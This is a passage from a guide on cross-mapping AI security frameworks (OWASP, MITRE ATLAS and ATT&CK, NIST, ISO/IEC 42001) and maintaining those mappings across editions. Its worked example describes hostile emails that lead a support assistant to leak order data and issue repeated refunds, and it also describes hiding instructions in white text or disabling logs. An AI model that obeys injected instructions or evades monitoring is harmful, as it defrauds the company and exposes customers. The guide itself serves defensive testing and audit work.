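| LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection | Behavioural integrity | Misuse |
| LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Both confidentiality goals | Privacy |
| LLM03:2025 Supply Chain | Service integrity, in part | Supply chain; poisoning |
| LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning | Behavioural integrity | Poisoning |
| LLM09:2025 Misinformation | Outside the review's scope | Unreliable outputs |
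| LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption | Availability and cost | Adversarial |

Only the second row matches closely. Most differences arise because the review sorts threats by what someone loses, while Huwyler often sorts them by how they start. Prompt injection can be both misuse and a failure of behavioural integrity, so neither classification is wrong, but a company that combined their statistics would be adding up different things.

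Some disagreements involve errors. Huwyler links privacy threats to Measure 2.7 in the NIST AI RMF, which covers security and resilience, although Measure 2.10 is specifically about privacy. Huwyler also links poisoning and drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, to ISO/IEC 42001 controls 6.3.1 and 6.4.1, which do not exist in the standard. An auditor who looked up these controls would quickly find that they are missing, but software that imported the links might not detect it.

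Measuring agreement properly would require two people to map the same entries to the same framework independently, using the same definitions. Even then, the raw percentage can be misleading. If each person links ten of 100 possible pairs of OWASP entries and ATLAS techniques, and only five of their links are the same, they agree on those five and on the 85 pairs that neither linked, or 90% of the total. Two people who each linked ten pairs at random would still agree on about 82%, because both would leave most pairs blank.

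Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In this example, 0.44 is a much better description of two crosswalks that share only half their links.

*From Models to Services* does report kappa. Its second author independently coded 30 of the 120 studies, and agreement with the first author ranged from 0.71 to 0.94 depending on the question. This is good agreement, but it concerns features of research papers, such as whether a study describes an attack or a defence. It doesn't show that the ratings of OWASP, ATLAS or ISO/IEC 42001 are reliable, because those ratings require more interpretation.

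A company can run a small version of this test on its own crosswalk. Two people could each map the same 30 findings, calculate kappa and discuss their differences. For the support assistant, the discussion might be more useful than the kappa score. If one person labelled the leak of Ben's order history as prompt injection and the other as excessive agency, they would learn that their instructions did not specify whether to record the cause, the condition or both.

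### Incidents and audit hours

Even good agreement would not show whether a joint record makes anyone safer. None of these three studies measured whether companies that use the frameworks together have fewer incidents or spend less time on audits.

The effect of joint records on audit time would be fairly easy to study. Researchers could give two groups of auditors the same 20 findings, one group with joint records and the other with separate files from the engineers, threat analysts and compliance team. They could then compare the hours each group spent and the number of missing controls it noticed. Both measures are necessary because a joint record could save time simply because auditors check less.

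Incident counts are harder to interpret. Companies that use several frameworks probably have larger security teams, so they might have fewer successful attacks for that reason alone. They might also report more incidents because they keep better logs. Comparing reported totals could therefore make the frameworks look better or worse than they are. A more informative test would be to send the same hostile emails to similar assistants at different companies, with permission, and count how often each assistant leaks another customer's data.

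## Keeping mappings correct when frameworks change

Even if two people agree on every row of a crosswalk, some rows can be wrong a year later because they point to entries in other organisations' documents, and those organisations publish new editions. In the 2026 edition of its LLM list, OWASP changed what eight of the ten numbers refer to.

### From the 2025 list to the 2026 list

The changes of scope in the table come mainly from Invicti's reading of the document.

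| 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Move | Change of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection | None | Wider: adds instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and hostile text that stays in an agent's memory |
| LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure | None | None reported |
| LLM03:2025 Supply Chain | LLM04:2026 Supply Chain | Down 1 | Includes misplaced trust in artefacts such as model files |
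| LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM05:2026 Data and Model Poisoning | Down 1 | Wider: takes in attacks on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model |
| LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling | LLM10:2026 Improper Output Handling | Down 5 | Wider: adds terminals that obey control codes in a model's output, and programs that fetch links automatically |
| LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | Up 3 | Little change; now refers readers to the agentic list |
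| LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage | LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure | Down 1 | Wider, with a new name: covers everything the application shows only to the model |
| LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM09:2026 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Down 1 | None |
| LLM09:2025 Misinformation | LLM07:2026 Misinformation | Up 2 | Wider: a wrong answer may set off a wrong action by other software, as well as mislead a person |
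| LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption | LLM06:2026 Unbounded Consumption | Up 4 | Reframed from denial of service to requests that cost the attacker little and the victim a lot |

Anyone who builds a conversion table should take the numbers from OWASP's own document, because secondary reports on the 2026 edition contain mistakes. Unbounded consumption rose four places, more than any other entry. Invicti reports this rise but calls the three-place rise of excessive agency the "biggest climb on the list", and whyaiman's *OWASP Top 10 LLM Security Risks 2026* makes the same mistake in slightly different words. Cyber Security News makes a more troublesome mistake by giving unbounded consumption its old number, LLM10.

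### A ticket tagged "LLM06"

Suppose that in June 2026 an engineer opened a ticket about the support assistant's unrestricted email tool and correctly tagged it "LLM06", meaning excessive agency. The company's crosswalk also had a row that correctly linked "LLM06" to AC-06 Least Privilege.

In September, someone loads the names of the 2026 entries into the ticketing software. The ticket now appears under Unbounded Consumption, so it goes to the person who manages the model's bills. That person sets a monthly spending limit and closes the ticket, even though the email tool still accepts any address.

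The crosswalk row is now wrong too, because it lists least privilege as a way to reduce runaway costs. A test log showing that the assistant can open only one customer's record would count as evidence of a spending control. No software would report an error, since "LLM06" is a valid ID in both editions.

A ticket's date doesn't settle which edition its author used, so somebody has to read the ticket to interpret a bare "LLM06". *From Models to Services*, a paper from November 2026, still uses LLM06 for excessive agency and LLM10 for unbounded consumption. That is legitimate because its reference list names the 2025 edition, but a reader who copied one sentence with a bare number would lose that information. OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition in its first 48 hours, so people are using both numberings at once. The year in an edition's name doesn't settle the question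 either, because OWASP released the 2025 edition in November 2024.

A script that converts old tickets in bulk can relabel the same ticket several times if it changes LLM03 to LLM04, then LLM04 to LLM05, and so on through the list. By the end, tickets about supply chain, poisoning, output handling and consumption all have the label LLM06, while tickets about system prompts, vector search and misinformation all have LLM07. Eight categories have become three, and nobody can use the labels to tell which original category a ticket belonged to. The safe way is to add ":2025" to every old label first and then look up each new label once.

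### An identifier that stayed while its meaning changed

OWASP changed the number for excessive agency but kept the concept. In ATT&CK version 19, released on 28 April 2026, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic in two and gave one of the new tactics the old identifier, so that identifier now refers to a different tactic.

| Tactic | Identifier | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Evasion, up to version 18 | TA0005 | Avoids detection, whether by hiding or by disabling security software |
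| Stealth, from version 19 | TA0005 | Hides among normal activity and leaves the defences intact |
| Defense Impairment, from version 19 | TA0112 | Breaks the defences so that defenders can't see or trust what is happening |

The old description of TA0005 includes uninstalling and disabling security software. It still appears in *Credential Access (TA0006)*, a page from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. MITRE now limits TA0005 to concealment "without modifying security controls".

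A saved search for TA0005 therefore still returns results, but for a narrower range of behaviour. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), a guide from a security software vendor, warns that anyone who doesn't add TA0112 will have a new blind spot. For example, hiding instructions to the support assistant in white text on a white background would be a form of stealth, but stopping the activity log from recording would be defense impairment, which a dashboard built on TA0005 alone would miss.

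ATLAS has a Defense Evasion tactic, AML.TA0007. In the July 2026 data file, MITRE still links it to ATT&CK tactic TA0005, which is now called Stealth. TA0005 has the same name in MITRE's later list of ATT&CK tactics. The ATLAS record lists its last modification as 9 April 2025, more than a year before the split, so a team that compared only successive ATLAS releases would have seen no change. Anyone using a newer ATLAS file should check whether this link has been updated.

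The link is still partly right. MITRE's example for the ATLAS tactic is evading AI-enabled security software such as malware detectors, which is close to Stealth. But disabling a detector is also a way to avoid detection. Under NIST's mapping method, the ATLAS tactic could once be called a subset of its ATT&CK counterpart, but "intersecting" is now more accurate.

The same problem affects individual techniques. AML.T0107 Exploitation for Defense Evasion refers to T1211, which MITRE has renamed Exploitation for Stealth. A new technique, T1687, now covers exploiting a flaw to break a defence. Whoever maintains the row for AML.T0107 has to decide whether to link it to one of these techniques or both.

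Storing names instead of numbers would not have prevented any of this. MITRE's separate ATT&CK matrix for mobile devices still has a tactic called Defense Evasion (TA0030).

### How often each framework changes

| Framework | Rhythm of release | Current edition |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Monthly | Changes each month |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Every April and October, with small corrections in between | Version 20, October 2026 |
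| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Last two editions about 20 months apart | 2026 |
| NIST AI RMF | One version since January 2023, with a second in draft | 1.0 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | One edition so far | 2023 |

ATLAS releases were irregular before the move to monthly releases that Cunningham and Dotter describe. An archived MITRE page lists updates in 18 different months between June 2021 and October 2025, with gaps of up to seven months.

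A row that links an ATLAS technique to an ISO control can go out of date many times because ATLAS changes, before the ISO control changes at all. OWASP's pinned appendix limits this problem, because a row that names its editions stays accurate for them. But readers can't tell from it whether the row also holds for an ATLAS release published after the appendix.

A company doesn't have to adopt every release immediately. It could finish an audit year on the 2025 LLM list, as long as every label identifies that edition. However, it would then be using the older, narrower description of prompt injection.

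### An update procedure

1. Store the edition with the identifier at both ends of every row.
2. When a new release comes out, compare it with the stored edition.
3. Sort the changes into renumbered, rescoped, split and removed.
4. Review the rows that those changes affect, and leave the others alone.
5. Add the new label without deleting the old one.

Comparing versions of a framework is easiest when the publisher provides the differences as data. MITRE publishes human-readable and machine-readable changelogs for ATT&CK that show the old and new value of each field side by side. It also released a conversion table showing what happened to each technique in the split tactic. ATT&CK Sync helps companies bring new versions into their own systems, and MITRE keeps a copy of the tool with the ATLAS software. The OWASP list has only ten entries, so a person can compare versions by reading them.

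Modification dates are a poor substitute for comparing the text. The ATLAS records for academic journals, public datasets and indirect prompt injection all have the same date, 27 May 2026, which looks like a bulk edit. But a raw text comparison can flag too much. NIST's change from "AI" to "SI" would show up as edits across much of a document without changing what an organisation has to do.

The four kinds of change need different amounts of work:

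| Change | Example | What to do with the row |
|---|---|---|
| Renumbered | LLM06:2025 becomes LLM03:2026, both Excessive Agency | A program can add the new identifier |
| Rescoped | System Prompt Leakage becomes Hidden Context Exposure | A person rereads both entries and checks the relationship and the evidence |
| Split | Defense Evasion becomes Stealth and Defense Impairment | A person chooses one new entry or both |
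| Removed | MITRE withdraws T1562 Impair Defenses | Follow the publisher's replacement if there is one; otherwise retire the row but keep it on file |

An entry's number and scope can change at the same time, as happened with hidden context exposure. A program that updates only the number still has to check its mapping against the wider scope. New entries need a separate review because they may require new rows, even though they don't make existing rows wrong.

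When MITRE removes an ATT&CK entry, it labels the entry "revoked" if there is a replacement and "deprecated" if there isn't, which helps with updating mappings. Even a deprecated entry can return. In October 2026, MITRE restored a mobile technique, Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, that had last appeared in version 11 (April 2022, according to MITRE's *Version History*). A company that had deleted its mapping rows for that technique would have had to write them again.

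Rescoping takes the most care because it can also make evidence out of date. Suppose the appliance company had met the 2025 entry on unbounded consumption with a limit on emails per hour. Invicti reports that counting requests is no longer enough and that OWASP now calls for token-based controls and spending caps. The old test log would still be genuine, but it would cover only part of the risk.

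The review would be short for the attack that leaked Ben's order history. If the company had written its joint record with the 2025 list, the entry for sensitive information disclosure would need only the new edition's label, and the entry for excessive agency would need only a new number. The prompt injection entry would need some thought because its scope now includes images. If the assistant can read photographs of broken parts that customers attach, the tester should try hiding instructions in one.

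The security software company Elastic supports a selective review. Its software flags only the detection rules with outdated mappings and shows which identifier is outdated, according to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*. Elastic updates the rules it supplies, while customers remap their own. Customers start with references to T1562, then decide whether each remaining Defense Evasion rule detects attempts to hide or attempts to disable defenses.

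Elastic's system also shows why old labels need to record which version of the framework they came from. Each alert stores its own copy of the mapping, and changing a rule affects only later alerts. A search for TA0005 can therefore return both old alerts labeled Defense Evasion and new ones labeled Stealth.

Rewriting the old labels, however, would make it harder for auditors to match tickets to earlier reports. If an audit report from March 2026 cites LLM06, the ticket behind it should still show LLM06:2025, with LLM03:2026 in a second field for current searches. Charts over time should use the second field. Otherwise, a company with twelve open tickets on excessive agency and two on unbounded consumption would see its "LLM06" count fall from twelve to two when the label changes meaning, even though engineers had fixed nothing.

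### The cost of upkeep

Mapping fewer frameworks would reduce this work, but the saving depends on which one the company drops. Suppose it has 60 rows for each of three frameworks, needs 30 minutes to compare two releases and takes 10 minutes to review a row. Suppose also that each monthly ATLAS release affects three rows. The yearly work for ATLAS would be:

12 × 30 minutes + 36 × 10 minutes = 12 hours

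The 2026 LLM list changed the scope of about seven in ten entries from the 2025 list. If the 60 rows were spread evenly across the entries, 42 would need review, which would take seven and a half hours, including comparing the two editions. Over the 20 months between editions, that averages about four and a half hours a year. ISO/IEC 42001 would have needed no work since 2023, so dropping it would have saved no time.

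These figures are invented, and they leave out any new tests that a wider scope requires. But they suggest that the rate of change matters more than the number of frameworks. Comparing ATLAS releases every three months would cut the 12 hours to eight or fewer, but a row could be outdated for up to three months. The company could save more time by mapping only the techniques that appear in its own findings instead of the whole catalogue.

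A company that imports all of OWASP's large crosswalk has 25 sets of editions to track. Most companies would do better to import only the few columns their staff use. An outdated row is worse than a missing one because people may rely on it instead of checking the source documents. If nobody at the appliance company works with ATT&CK, the company could leave ATT&CK identifiers out of its records. When an investigation needs them, staff could check what each identifier currently names and then follow the references in ATLAS.

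## How engineers, compliance teams and auditors share the work

Labels are worth maintaining only if people use them, which mostly happens when one team hands work to another. Suppose the appliance company wants version 2.0 of its support assistant to pay refunds. The engineers propose a tool that the model can call to pay refunds of up to $50, while a person must approve larger ones. The release then goes through six steps.

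| Step | Who acts | Main framework | What they receive | What they hand on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Software engineering and customer support | OWASP Top 10 lists | The proposal for the refund tool | The tool's permissions, and the risk entries that apply |
| Threat modelling | A threat analyst in the security team | MITRE ATLAS | The permissions and risk entries | Attack sequences to test |
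| Testing | A tester who did not build the tool | OWASP's testing documents | The sequences and a test copy of the assistant | Findings, with logs |
| Risk acceptance | Head of customer support, with a compliance officer | NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 | The repaired findings and the risk that remains | A signed decision with a limit and an end date |
| Monitoring | Security team and customer support | MITRE ATLAS | The decision and a list of events to watch for | Alerts and monthly counts |
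| Audit | An auditor from outside these teams | ISO/IEC 42001 | The rules, decisions and logs | Failures that the company must correct |

### From the proposal to the launch

The Top 10 lists suit a design review because engineers can use them before there is anything to test. For excessive agency (LLM03:2026), the engineers should ask how much the tool may pay without human approval. For misinformation (LLM07:2026), they should ask what happens if the model pays someone by mistake.

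The engineers also need requirements that a tester can check later. OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) has 191 of them at three levels, and OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* says the requirements include human approval for high-impact actions. For the refund tool, the engineers write: "A person approves any refund that takes the total refunded on an order above $50."

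The threat analyst uses the design to write out an attack step by step. A hostile email arrives (AML.T0093), the model follows the email's instructions (AML.T0051.001), and the model calls the refund tool (AML.T0053). None of these techniques specifically covers repeated refund requests, but seeing the steps in order helps the analyst notice that the design doesn't specify what happens after the first payment. The analyst then adds repeated requests to the test plan.

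The tester can start with AITG-APP-01, a prompt injection test case in OWASP's AI Testing Guide. The training company Practical DevSecOps recommends running it before release. The tester sends the same 100 hostile emails in three separate sessions, and 4, 9 and 5 of them produce more than one refund. The worst email triggers six $50 payments for a $60 order, because the tool checks each request against the limit but doesn't count earlier payments.

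Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attack success rate applies only to the session in which it was measured, and that an auditor may not be able to reproduce it. They suggest repeating the test to get a rough benchmark, which here would be the average of 6%. The tester should still report all three counts, because the average doesn't show how much the sessions differed.

The engineers then change the tool to add up all payments on an order, refuse any total above the order's price, and hold any total above $50 for approval. Cheah's argument that security teams can offer only statistical assurances about AI applies to how often the model requests a second refund. But ordinary code determines whether the tool pays it, and the tester can check that code directly, as in the tests of the record and recipient limits.

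One risk remains, since a dishonest customer can still talk the model into a single undeserved refund. The head of customer support expects about 20 such cases a month:

20 × $50 = $1,000 a month at most

Having a person approve all 2,000 small refunds each month would take 100 hours at three minutes each, so the head of customer support accepts the loss for six months. The engineers shouldn't make this decision because they aren't responsible for the refund budget. The compliance officer shouldn't make it either, but checks that the head of customer support has the authority to accept a loss of that size.

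After the launch, the security team watches for requests that the tool refuses. Each one means that the model made a mistake or somebody manipulated it, and an analyst should add an ATLAS technique only after finding hostile text in the email. Customer support also re-examines 100 of the month's small refunds. Two false claims among them would suggest about 40 in the whole month, twice the number the company accepted. A sample that small has a wide margin of error, but finding two would be a good reason to check more refunds and reconsider the decision early.

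### One finding for three readers

The repeated refunds are recorded as finding SA-31. An engineer, a compliance officer and an auditor each need a different explanation of it, but four things must be the same in all three explanations.

| What must stay identical | Content | What could go wrong if it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | SA-31 | One weakness looks like three |
| System | Support assistant 2.0, refund tool | The auditor checks a version without the weakness |
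| Framework entries and editions | LLM01:2026, LLM03:2026 and ASI02:2026; AML.T0051.001 and AML.T0053 in ATLAS 2026.07; A.9.2 in ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Readers look up different descriptions |
| Evidence | Log T-118 of the attack, 20 August 2026; log T-126 of the retest, 27 August 2026 | Someone closes the finding on the strength of the wrong test |

The three explanations could read as follows.

| Reader | Text |
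|---|---|
| Engineer | The refund tool ignores earlier payments on the same order. One email produced six payments of $50 on a $60 order. Make the tool add up all payments, refuse totals above the order's price, and hold totals above $50 for approval. Test this by calling the tool directly. |
| Compliance officer | An outsider could make the assistant pay more than the company owed, without the approval that our rules require. Engineering repaired the tool on 26 August. The head of customer support has accepted the remaining risk of false claims of up to $50 each until 1 March 2027. |
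| Auditor | The rule is that a person approves any refund that takes an order's total above $50. It failed on 20 August and held in the retest on 27 August. To check it since then, compare the payment ledger with the approval log. The tester did not build the tool. |

The compliance officer doesn't need a copy of the hostile email, and each extra copy gives someone another chance to reuse it. The auditor should be able to read the email on request. None of the three texts should make the weakness seem milder than the logs show. If the compliance version described the attack as "theoretical", a manager might accept a risk that a tester had already shown to be real.

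Teams can use software to exchange the shared fields. STIX suits the analyst's threat data, and OSCAL suits the compliance team's controls. Both files have to include the number SA-31, or nobody will be able to connect the records.

### From a requirement to sampled evidence

An auditor starts with a requirement and works towards records of what people and software actually did. For the refund tool, the route looks like this:

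1. The requirement is A.9.2 in ISO/IEC 42001, which calls for processes for the responsible use of AI systems.
2. The company's own rule makes it specific: a person approves any refund that takes an order's total above $50.
3. The control is the approval step inside the refund tool.
4. The population is every such refund since the launch, taken from the payment ledger.
5. The auditor picks a sample and looks for an approval for each refund, with a name and a time before the payment.

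An auditor's check can fail only if the sample could include failures. If the auditor picked refunds from the approval log, every one would have an approval, so the check could never find a missing one. To check testing after changes, the auditor should likewise take a list of changes to the assistant's tools from the code history and ask for the test log for each, because a folder of test logs covers only the changes that somebody tested.

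A sample can also miss rare failures. Suppose there were 1,200 refunds above the limit in a year and 12 of them had no approval. A random sample of 60 would miss all 12 about 54% of the time. Here the auditor can use a program to compare the whole ledger with the approval log instead. The auditor can then spend the time saved on questions that need judgement, such as whether the approvers read the customer's email or approved 40 refunds in two minutes.

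Some controls don't produce records that an auditor can easily check. In its advice on using the Top 10 for web applications as a standard, OWASP notes that an assessor can check whether logging and monitoring are effective only by interviewing people and sampling responses to incidents. For the support assistant, the auditor could choose three alerts and ask the people on duty what they did after each one.

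A row in a crosswalk can help the auditor decide what to ask for. In NIST's crosswalk, Govern 1.5, on planning regular reviews of risk management, corresponds to three ISO/IEC 42001 clauses on assessing and treating risks. The company could reasonably offer the minutes of one review as evidence for both frameworks. But the row itself isn't evidence about any company, because it is the same for all of them, whether or not they have held a review.

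Beard points out that governance documents have the same limit. The company's written rule was correct when the tool paid $300 for a $60 order, but it didn't prevent the payment.

### Words that help and words that mislead

Without shared labels, an engineer might record a weakness as a "refund bug", an analyst as a "prompt attack" and a compliance officer as a "payment incident", and the company would count it three times. Labels also separate events that sound alike. "The AI paid the wrong customer" could describe an attack or an ordinary mistake, and these need different investigations.

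But people can use the same word and still misunderstand each other, and because the word sounds official they are less likely to ask.

| Phrase | What the speaker may mean | What the listener may hear | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We removed the risk" | An engineer has repaired a weakness | The expected loss, likelihood times harm, is now zero | "We fixed SA-31. False claims may still cost up to $1,000 a month" |
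| "OWASP compliant" | The product has a feature related to each entry | An independent body has checked the product | "A tester tried these seven entries on version 2.0 and did not test the other three" |
| "We have ATLAS coverage" | The activity log records the technique | The company can stop the technique | "We log it", "we get an alert" or "we block it" |

A Top 10 list isn't a certification, so nobody can grant "OWASP compliance". OWASP calls its web Top 10 the "bare minimum" as a coding or testing standard and discourages claims of full coverage "because it's simply untrue". Such claims are hard to support partly because the categories are broad. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), a penetration tester's view of the web list, points out that half the list's categories now cover more than 30 kinds of software weakness each. A supplier could test for one of those kinds and tick the whole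 category.

Microsoft's *OWASP COMPLIANCE*, a page about its tools for governing agents, illustrates the problem. It marks all ten entries of the agentic list as "Covered", then advises companies to add the layered defences described in a separate document on limitations. The toolkit can also run in a mode that allows actions by default, or in one that only logs them. If the appliance company installed it in logging mode, the refund tool could keep overpaying even though the page marks every entry as covered. A buyer who read only the table might miss the advice to add other defences.

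"ATLAS coverage" can mislead in a similar way. The security team might colour AML.T0053 green because the activity log stores every tool call. The log would record all six payments, which would help the investigation but wouldn't recover the money.

### The link to buyers' audits

Buyers usually can't examine a supplier's code, so they rely on certificates and reports, which use different terms from engineers' risk lists. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), published on 25 May, connects the two by mapping the requirements of AIUC-1, the certifiable standard for agents, to the OWASP agentic list and back.

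Suppose the appliance company is considering buying a returns agent whose supplier has an AIUC-1 certificate. The company's engineers are worried about ASI02:2026 Tool Misuse and Exploitation. They can use the crosswalk to find the related AIUC-1 requirements, then read in the supplier's audit report how the assessors checked each one. If an auditor raises a requirement with the supplier, the supplier's engineers can use the crosswalk to find the risk it is meant to reduce.

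Buyers may get the most use from OWASP's list of eight areas where AIUC-1 might need new or broader requirements. These particularly concern agents' identities, containment while an agent runs, monitoring of the system's architecture, proof of where components came from, and control over data formats. A certified supplier may handle all of these well, but the certificate is little evidence that it does. AIUC-1 changes every quarter, so a buyer should check whether a later version has filled any of the gaps.

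The evidence behind a crosswalk row could be an attack test, a technical control or only a policy, and a buyer worried about tool misuse should want the test. According to the podcast *AIUC-1*, the audit report is 100 pages long and replaces about 70% of the back-and-forth over a buyer's questionnaire. That estimate comes from people who sell the audit, since the guests were from AIUC, the company behind the standard, and the auditing firm Schellman.

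The process takes most organisations four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. AIUC's own team looks for gaps, helps the supplier to close them and then runs the attack tests. Schellman then evaluates the evidence and does not act as an adviser. That separation is valuable, but AIUC still runs the tests after helping to close the gaps.

Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, has wider doubts. AIUC sells the insurance, writes the standard, accredits the auditors and issues the certificates, and Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies paid by the companies they rate. The supplier also chooses which agent to certify. Zeltser still considers the report useful evidence and advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly retest results. For the returns agent,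 buyers would most need to know whether the certified version could pay refunds.

Buyers are likely to see these certificates more often. In August 2026 Lovable became the first coding-agent platform with AIUC-1 certification, which it sought in order to satisfy corporate purchasing departments (Stan, 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*). In October the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, joined AIUC in offering a combined review, which the partners call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). SOC 2 is an established type of report on a service company's general controls, and Zeltser notes that its scope leaves out the agent-specific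 risks that AIUC-1 addresses.

### Insurers read the same catalogues

Insurers have begun to use OWASP and MITRE catalogues when they decide what to cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026, revised June 2026) compares 55 threats, many of them from these catalogues, with 26 insurance products, older policy types and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations.

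| Public position | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer claims to cover the threat | 243 | 17.0% |
| Unclear: the policy neither names nor excludes it | 127 | 8.9% |
| The insurer excludes the threat | 91 | 6.4% |
| No position, or too little public evidence | 969 | 67.8% |

Leung and colleagues worked mainly from insurers' public statements, including marketing, and did not read customers' contracts. They treat the number of covered combinations as an upper bound. A company should therefore use the study to prepare questions for its broker and rely on the policy for the answers.

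The support assistant almost exactly matches a threat in the study that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". This is an agent that has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. No insurance product in the study explicitly covers or excludes it. Leung and colleagues recommend removing one of the three elements before considering insurance, and the company partly does this by limiting which records the assistant can open.

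The availability of insurance is a poor guide to what engineers should fix first, because an insurer may prefer a threat whose losses it can estimate and limit. Leung and colleagues cite a companion paper that compared the same 55 threats with 3,054 public incidents. Insurers claimed that seven products covered model drift, which had no recorded incidents, but only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent threat in recent incidents.

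Outside readers also need to know which edition of the OWASP list is being cited. In the study, "OWASP LLM03" means supply chain, as in the 2025 list, not excessive agency. Policy wording can also lag behind new lists. OWASP published a list of risks in agents' skills in March 2026, and none of the products in the study had updated its wording for it.

If an insurer asks the appliance company about tool misuse, the company should base its answer on SA-31 and its logs. A sales manager who wrote from memory that a person approves every large refund might be wrong, and the insurer could use that error to dispute a later claim.

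### Framework fatigue

Captain Compliance's *Closing the AI Audit Gap* (2026) opens by saying that internal audit teams "are not short on frameworks" for AI. Many engineers would agree. Someone who has to fill in five sets of identifiers for every finding will eventually copy them from the previous one. The form will look complete, but filling it in will have taken time from testing, so adding another framework could make the records look better while making the assistant less safe.

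Most of the work comes from treating each framework as a separate project. The company needed one attack and one retest for SA-31, and the engineers, the compliance team and the auditor all used the same two logs. If each group had commissioned its own test, the company would have paid for three tests and might have ended up with three different descriptions of the refund tool. Dropping the frameworks wouldn't necessarily stop box-ticking, since Thoughtworks has also seen it in teams without a shared vocabulary.

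This reply works only if the company is willing to delete labels it doesn't use. Once a year, it could check whether each kind of label has changed anyone's decisions. An ATLAS identifier that led an analyst to test repeated refunds, for example, was worth recording. The company should remove any column that nobody has looked at since the last audit, unless a customer or law requires it.

### A minimum for a small team

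A company with three engineers and no compliance department can do a useful version of this work in a few days, using one OWASP list, ATLAS for a few scenarios, and one governance standard.

1. Go through one OWASP list and mark each entry as relevant, irrelevant or untested. The 2026 LLM list is a good default because it includes excessive agency. A team whose agents keep memories or work with other agents may get more from the agentic list.
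2. Pick the three outcomes that would hurt most and write each as a sequence of ATLAS techniques. For each sequence, choose a control outside the model that would stop it, and test that control directly.
3. Take a few habits from one governance standard: a named owner for each AI system, a written decision on each remaining risk, and a date for looking at it again. The NIST AI RMF is enough for this. ISO/IEC 42001 makes more sense once customers ask for a certificate.

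The results fit in a spreadsheet with one row per finding. Its columns should match the fields in the joint record for the leaked order history, although most rows will need only one or two framework labels.

One person may have to do the work of several departments, but the person who built a control shouldn't be the only one to test it. In a team of two, each person can test the other's controls. They should repeat the tests whenever the assistant gets a new tool, a new model or wider access to data.

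AISVS Level 1 is a sensible next step because OWASP intends it as a baseline for every AI system. Teams can postpone crosswalks until a customer asks a question in another framework's terms.
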